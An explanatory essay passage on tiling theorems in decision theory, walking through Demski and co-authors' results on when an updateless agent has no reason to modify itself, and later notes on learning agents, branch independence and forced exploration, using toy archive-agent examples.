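In 2010 Dai replaced UDT 1.0 with UDT 1.1, which compares whole policies instead of single actions. It chooses "green both times" because that policy is worth the most. Demski and his co-authors give a very short proof that if utility depends only on outward behaviour, a UDT 1.1 agent never strictly prefers a policy that modifies itself. For any policy that involves self-modification, there is another in which the agent only pretends to make each modification, in a way that looks the same from outside, and then behaves as the modification would have made it behave. For example, a robot that planned to solder a new rule into its circuits could imitate the soldering and follow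 the rule anyway. Both policies produce the same outward behaviour, so they are equally good.

The authors find this unsatisfying because the agent makes a single choice that covers every later situation, so it never has to trust anybody. This breaks the Vingean principle that an agent should be able to trust a successor whose actions it can't predict. The approach is also impractical. With 20 possible observations and two actions for each, UDT 1.0 evaluates 40 actions, while UDT 1.1 has to compare about a million (2^20) policies.

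### What the theorem says

The theorem for UDT 1.0 is more interesting because the agent does have to rely on choices that it makes separately. Under the theorem's five assumptions, the agent never strictly prefers an action that modifies it to the best action that doesn't.

Suppose an archive agent makes two choices. On Monday it picks a compression format, either small or fast. On Tuesday it decides whether to delete the originals or keep them. The values of the four combinations are:

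| Monday's choice | Delete on Tuesday | Keep on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Small format | 8 | 5 |
| Fast format | 6 | 4 |

On Monday the agent could also rewrite its own program to fix what it does on Tuesday. The first assumption, *limited self-modification*, is that a rewrite fixes the response to exactly one other observation and does not trigger further rewrites. The other four each supply a step of the argument that the agent has no reason to do it:

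1. *Fine-grained fairness.* Rewriting Tuesday's response is worth exactly as much as pretending to rewrite it, given that the program already had that response. Choosing the small format and fixing "delete" is therefore worth 8, like the top left cell of the table. Every other rewrite also corresponds to a cell, so none is worth more than 8.
2. *Faith in joint argmax.* Choosing the small format, and leaving Tuesday to "whichever action belongs to the best combination", is worth at least 8. (The argmax, or highest-valued choice, is "joint" because it picks both actions together.)
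3. *Action coordination.* The agent is certain that the Tuesday action in the best combination is also the one it would pick if it considered Tuesday alone.
4. *Knowledge of decision procedure.* The agent is certain that on Tuesday it will do whatever the rule of UDT 1.0 picks. The condition in step 2 therefore tells it nothing new, and it can drop the condition. Choosing the small format, with no rewrite, is worth at least 8.

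Leaving its program alone is therefore at least as good as any rewrite. The agent only has to know that its action will be the output of a certain rule, not that it will delete the originals on Tuesday. In this respect the theorem satisfies the Vingean principle. Unlike the proof-based manager, the agent can approve its later self without first proving that each particular action is safe.

"No strict preference" is a weak conclusion, however. In the example, fixing "delete" and leaving the program alone are both worth 8, so the agent is indifferent, and the theorem gives it no reason to refrain from rewriting itself.

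### How much the assumptions ask

Any theorem of this kind needs some fairness assumption, because it would fail in a world that punished every agent for keeping its program. Demski and his co-authors would call it fair to punish an agent for walking east, since it could walk another way, but unfair to punish it for being written in C++ instead of Python. An earlier theorem, in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), similarly assumes that what an agent expects to observe doesn't depend on whether it has modified itself. The paper calls this assumption reasonable if "some integrity of the agent's internals" can be taken for granted.

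The assumption of limited self-modification is unrealistic, as the authors say, since real rewrites can change a whole program. They expect to be able to relax the assumption a good deal, but not to remove every limit. An agent that learns from experience can't find out whether a permanent change was good, because it never sees all the consequences.

Action coordination rules out cases like the red and green buttons, where the best pair of presses is green and green, but a distrustful agent that considers the second press alone picks red. The authors first tried a cruder assumption, that if one policy is at least as good as another overall, each of its actions must also look at least as good when the agent considers it alone. They rejected this as a bold and unjustifiable assumption that the agent believes its own decisions are good. Theorem 3, set out above, relies on several premises instead,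 though the second still partly assumes that the agent believes this.

Faith in joint argmax is the strongest of the five assumptions. It concerns what the agent *expects* when it has only a description of its later action, and is easy to confuse with the harmless knowledge that picking the highest-valued option gets the highest value. Suppose that on Monday the agent hasn't yet done Tuesday's calculation, and gives an 80% chance that the result will be "delete" and a 20% chance that it will be "keep". The small format is then worth 0.8 · 8 + 0.2 · 5 = 7.4, while a rewrite that fixes "delete" is worth 8, so the agent prefers to rewrite itself even though it is certain that it will follow its rule.

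To satisfy the assumption, the agent would have to value the choice it has not yet calculated at 8 or more. Demski and his co-authors compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They concede that the assumption comes close to violating the Vingean principle, since the agent must judge how good its future choice will be as accurately as if it already knew the choice.

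Because the assumption includes the words "or more", it also holds for an agent that wrongly values its later choice at 9, and that agent has even less reason to change itself. The theorem therefore covers agents with too much confidence in themselves as well as agents whose confidence is accurate. For example, a broken archive routine that rates its own verdicts highly could satisfy the assumption.

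### Where the self-knowledge comes from

The theorem assumes that the agent is certain, with probability 1, of its own decision procedure. It does not derive this certainty from the agent's source code, its experience, or what a larger agent has told it. Schwarz made a similar complaint about functional decision theory. Even an agent that reads its own source code learns only what the program should do, while the theorem requires the agent to be right about what it *will* do.

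Demski and his co-authors address the difference in a footnote, where they say that hardware details don't matter so long as the hardware runs the software faithfully. Suppose instead there is a 1% chance that a bad core will turn "delete" into "keep" on Tuesday. If the agent takes this into account, leaving the program alone is worth 0.99 · 8 + 0.01 · 5 = 7.97. A rewrite that fixes "delete" is still worth 8, because in the model a rewrite always works. So the agent would rewrite itself to avoid a hardware fault, even though in reality the new program would run on the same core.

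Demski's follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust* (2025), gives every action some subjective chance of disrupting the agent's computation. The earlier model treated self-modifying actions as a special class whose effects are known and certain. The new assumption is closer to the situation of an embedded agent, for which carrying a cup of coffee past its own circuits might be as risky as using a soldering iron on them. Demski regards the paper as an incremental improvement.

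The theorem also requires a great deal of calculation. *Understanding Trust* doesn't list logical omniscience among its assumptions, but a later note on the theorem, *Tiling Without Omniscience*, describes it as requiring both omniscience and a coherent prior, one that obeys the probability axioms. That description is fair, because the formulas put one expected value inside another, so the agent must have accurate beliefs about its own beliefs. The authors acknowledge that the best framework they know for this, by Christiano and others, can't run on a real computer.

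### A prior that has not had time to think

A more realistic agent would start with a program such as a logical inductor, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it calculates. A logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, because it has done little calculation. This is a problem for an updateless agent in particular, because if it always did what its earliest self would have wanted, it would be acting on its least informed beliefs.

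Demski, Hsia and Rapoport think the agent should use its prior only when it has a reason to, and they illustrate this with a variant of counterfactual mugging. The coin is now biased, and every degree of bias is equally likely at the start. Omega shows the agent some practice tosses before the real one. What the agent should do depends on how Omega makes its prediction:

- Omega might ask what the agent would do after seeing *these* practice tosses. The agent should then use them to estimate the bias, and pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11. After ten heads in a row that probability is 11/12, so paying is worth −$10 · 11/12 + $100 · 1/12, a loss of about 83 cents, and the agent should refuse.
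- Omega might instead average over all the practice tosses that the agent could have seen, and pay out the $100 with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of paying. The agent should then ignore the practice tosses and pay, as with a fair coin.

In the first case, an updateless agent behaves just like one that updates, because its choice after these tosses doesn't affect how it fares in other possibilities. The authors want an agent to treat the results of its own calculations the same way, overriding its ignorant early beliefs unless it has a good reason not to.

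They don't yet know how to build one. It isn't even clear what such an agent observes when it thinks for another minute. If the observation is its whole new set of beliefs, it has to assign probabilities to statements that list all those beliefs, and these statements are far longer than any it has considered before. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified logical inductor that treats each change in its beliefs as an ordinary update on an observation of this kind. The authors suggest further conditions on how beliefs about long statements should fit with beliefs about short ones, and conjecture that some version of these conditions would lead to a tiling theorem.

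### Learning instead of omniscience

*Tiling Without Omniscience* tries to supply that theorem. It is an unrefereed, unsigned note on a personal website, and it is undated, though it cites a September 2025 manuscript by Demski. The author is very probably Eduard Kapelko, who wrote *Cyclic Ablation* (2025). On the site's home page, the author calls himself Ed, says he is doing a PhD in mathematics, and lists a paper on "cyclic ablation" among his projects.

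The note first covers the case where the agent's faith in its later choice is slightly too low. In the archive example, the agent valued that choice at 7.4 instead of 8, an error of 0.6. The original proof uses the faith assumption only once, and its other steps don't enlarge the error. The agent can therefore prefer a rewrite by at most 0.6, which is exactly the advantage that fixing "delete" had.

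The next step is to show that the error shrinks with experience. For this the note uses *bounded rational inductive agents*, which Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer introduced in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023). An agent of this type faces a long series of decisions, and each time it picks an option and estimates the reward. Various hypotheses compete to advise it. Each one recommends an option and promises a reward. Two requirements keep the agent honest:

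- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects to get, the agent has to test it. It may go on ignoring the hypothesis only if the tests show that the promised rewards don't arrive.
- Over time, the agent's average reward must not fall short of its average estimate.

Suppose the archive agent repeats its Monday and Tuesday choices every week. One hypothesis is that choosing the small format and deleting will earn it 7.9. Whenever the agent tests this, it gets 8 on average, so it never finds grounds to reject the hypothesis. Its estimates must therefore rise to at least 7.9. The same argument applies to any other number below 8. Since its rewards must keep up with its estimates, its average reward approaches 8, even though nobody told it which combination was best.

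The error disappears only on average, so the agent can keep making mistakes forever. Suppose that it keeps the originals by mistake in weeks 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, through all the square numbers, and loses 3 each time. After 10,000 weeks it has made 100 mistakes, for an average loss of 0.03 a week, and that average keeps falling towards 0. The best combination in the table beats every other by at least 2, and the note shows that with such a gap, the share of weeks in which the agent picks the best one approaches 100%. It doesn't establish when that share reaches 99% or identify the bad weeks in advance.

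The other steps of the original proof also relied on omniscience. An agent that is still learning may be wrong about which action is best, what its rule will pick, or whether a rewrite is worth the same as the pretence. Each of these mistakes adds another error, and the note argues that these errors also vanish on average under what it calls the *minimal condition for rationality*. This condition requires only that the agent learn the true rewards of the combinations it tries, and that its probabilities for the comparisons it uses in choosing match how often they turn out true.

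According to the note, the agent then needs no further assumption of self-trust. It simply picks the option with the highest estimate. It doesn't also need to believe that its estimates are probably accurate, which would require a belief about that belief, and so on. The agent is like the archive routine that had only rules in this respect. Its rule works well if the estimates are good, and the agent doesn't have to confirm that they are.

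The claim that omniscience is gone needs some caution, though. At several points the proofs rely on conditions, taken from *Understanding Trust*, on how the agent's beliefs fit together. *Understanding Trust* lists these conditions among its conjectures, in a part it calls very preliminary. At best, the note shows how the theorem would work for a learning agent whose beliefs met them.

### When the better row loses

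Learning isn't enough by itself, because the agent can know every payoff exactly and still have a reason to rewrite itself. The note gives a small example. An agent chooses a row after one observation and a column after another:

| | Left column | Right column |
|---|---|---|
| Top row | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Bottom row | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The top row is better by 0.1 in either column. But suppose the agent's two choices are linked, so that if it chooses the top row it will choose the right column, and if it chooses the bottom row it will choose the left. UDT 1.0 evaluates each row by supposing that the agent chooses both that row and the column linked to it. The top row is then worth 0.2 and the bottom row 0.8, so the agent chooses the bottom row.

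Given the link, this choice is sensible, and it has the same structure as taking one box in Newcomb's problem. But the agent can now do better by modifying itself. If it takes the top row and rewrites itself to choose the left column, it gets 0.9. The most it can get without a rewrite is 0.8, so it prefers the rewrite by 0.1, and further learning won't change that.

The note excludes such cases by requiring *branch independence*, which means that the agent's choice after one observation gives it no information about its choice after the other. It also requires one row to be the best in every column. Under both conditions, the agent picks the row that is best in the table.

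Branch independence is sufficient but not always necessary. In a second example from the note, the payoffs are 0.9 and 0.8 in the top row and 0.7 and 0.6 in the bottom row. The choices are linked again, because the agent has a 30% chance of choosing the left column if it takes the top row and a 60% chance if it takes the bottom row. The expected payoff is 0.3 · 0.9 + 0.7 · 0.8 = 0.83 for the top row and 0.6 · 0.7 + 0.4 · 0.6 = 0.66 for the bottom row. No link could reverse this order, because the worst payoff in the top row is higher than the best in the bottom row.

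Still, the condition is demanding for an agent whose choices all come from one program. If it learns that it was reckless after one observation, it has some reason to expect that it will be reckless after the next. Much of the appeal of updateless decision theory also comes from problems with this kind of link, such as the prisoner's dilemma against a copy.

According to the note, the theorem doesn't need branch independence if the row the agent *actually* chooses is the best in every column, which the agent can check from its own estimates. The first example fails this check because the agent chooses the bottom row and the top row is better in both columns, so the theorem does not apply. When the check succeeds, the agent has no lasting reason to change itself, but its policy may be worse than one the check excludes.

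### Forced exploration

The other solution is for the agent to commit to trying every combination of row and column repeatedly, but less and less often. For example, it could explore in every round whose number is a perfect square. After a million rounds, it would have explored 1,000 times, or in 0.1% of rounds, and tried each of the four combinations about 250 times. It would have learned that the top row with the left column gives a reward of 0.9. If it then commits to that combination as a whole, the old link between its choices no longer matters. Its average reward approaches 0.9, which it could not increase by rewriting itself.

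The agent can learn what an irreversible rewrite is worth without carrying it out. Under the fairness assumption, a rewrite is worth the same as the combination of actions it would produce, and the agent can try that combination directly. The note's argument therefore avoids the problem that nobody can observe all the consequences of a permanent change. But it depends heavily on the assumption that a rewrite fixes one response and has no other effects.

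Exploration could still lead the agent to do something irreversible, such as deleting an original that it should keep by its own estimates. Under the theorem, the loss is negligible because the share of exploratory rounds falls to zero, but this doesn't prevent one of those rounds from destroying the archive. According to the note, an agent that makes only one decision can't use the method at all.

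The proof also assumes that the average reward for each combination stays the same. If a core goes bad in the second year, "delete" may be worth less than before. The agent explores less and less often, so by then it will be slow to discover any alternative that has become better. The archive manager's one-off test had a similar weakness.

### One reasoner trusting another

In all these theorems, the agent and its later self share the same beliefs. The note's comparison between keeping the program and rewriting it depends on this, because it uses the same estimates at the same moment for both options. The note leaves open what happens if the successor learns for itself and forms its own estimates. It suggests that *Communication & Trust* might help here, and that an agent might tell its successor which comparisons matter and what standard to meet, without predicting what the successor will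 do.

Some partial results exist for agents that learn. *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski's invitation to join his research on tiling, mentions a theorem by Eisenstat for an agent based on a logical inductor. Under a restrictive condition, the inductor eventually learns to trust its own sequence of actions over any other that an efficient program could produce, but only for a fixed number of steps ahead. Demski writes in the comments that he has lost interest in the Löbian approach to tiling because results about probability seem strong enough and need "much less suspicious-looking solutions".

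One reader there doubted that so much theory was necessary. If some part of a learning algorithm always stayed fixed, the system might become very capable without having to approve a full rewrite of itself. Demski replied that when we don't know what algorithm a system has learned, we can't rule out that it contains agents with their own views about self-improvement. Keeping the outer part of the program fixed doesn't determine what those agents would do.

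His plans have since moved from an agent that trusts itself to a pair of reasoners. One description of his research for MATS, a mentoring programme, begins with self-trust as the simpler but "already difficult" case. In another, he gives less priority to perfecting updateless decision theory and turns to agents that update on what they observe. He wants to model them as two logical inductors and ask when one should trust the other. The first represents human scientific and philosophical progress and the second the progress of AI, since he says he wants to find out when people can justifiably trust AI systems.

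The archive manager and its routine are more like two inductors than like a single agent with one prior. The manager has its own evidence, and its estimate of how often the routine is right may differ from the routine's estimate. An agent that follows UDT 1.0 on Monday and Tuesday never has to settle such a disagreement, because it uses the same prior to choose on both days.
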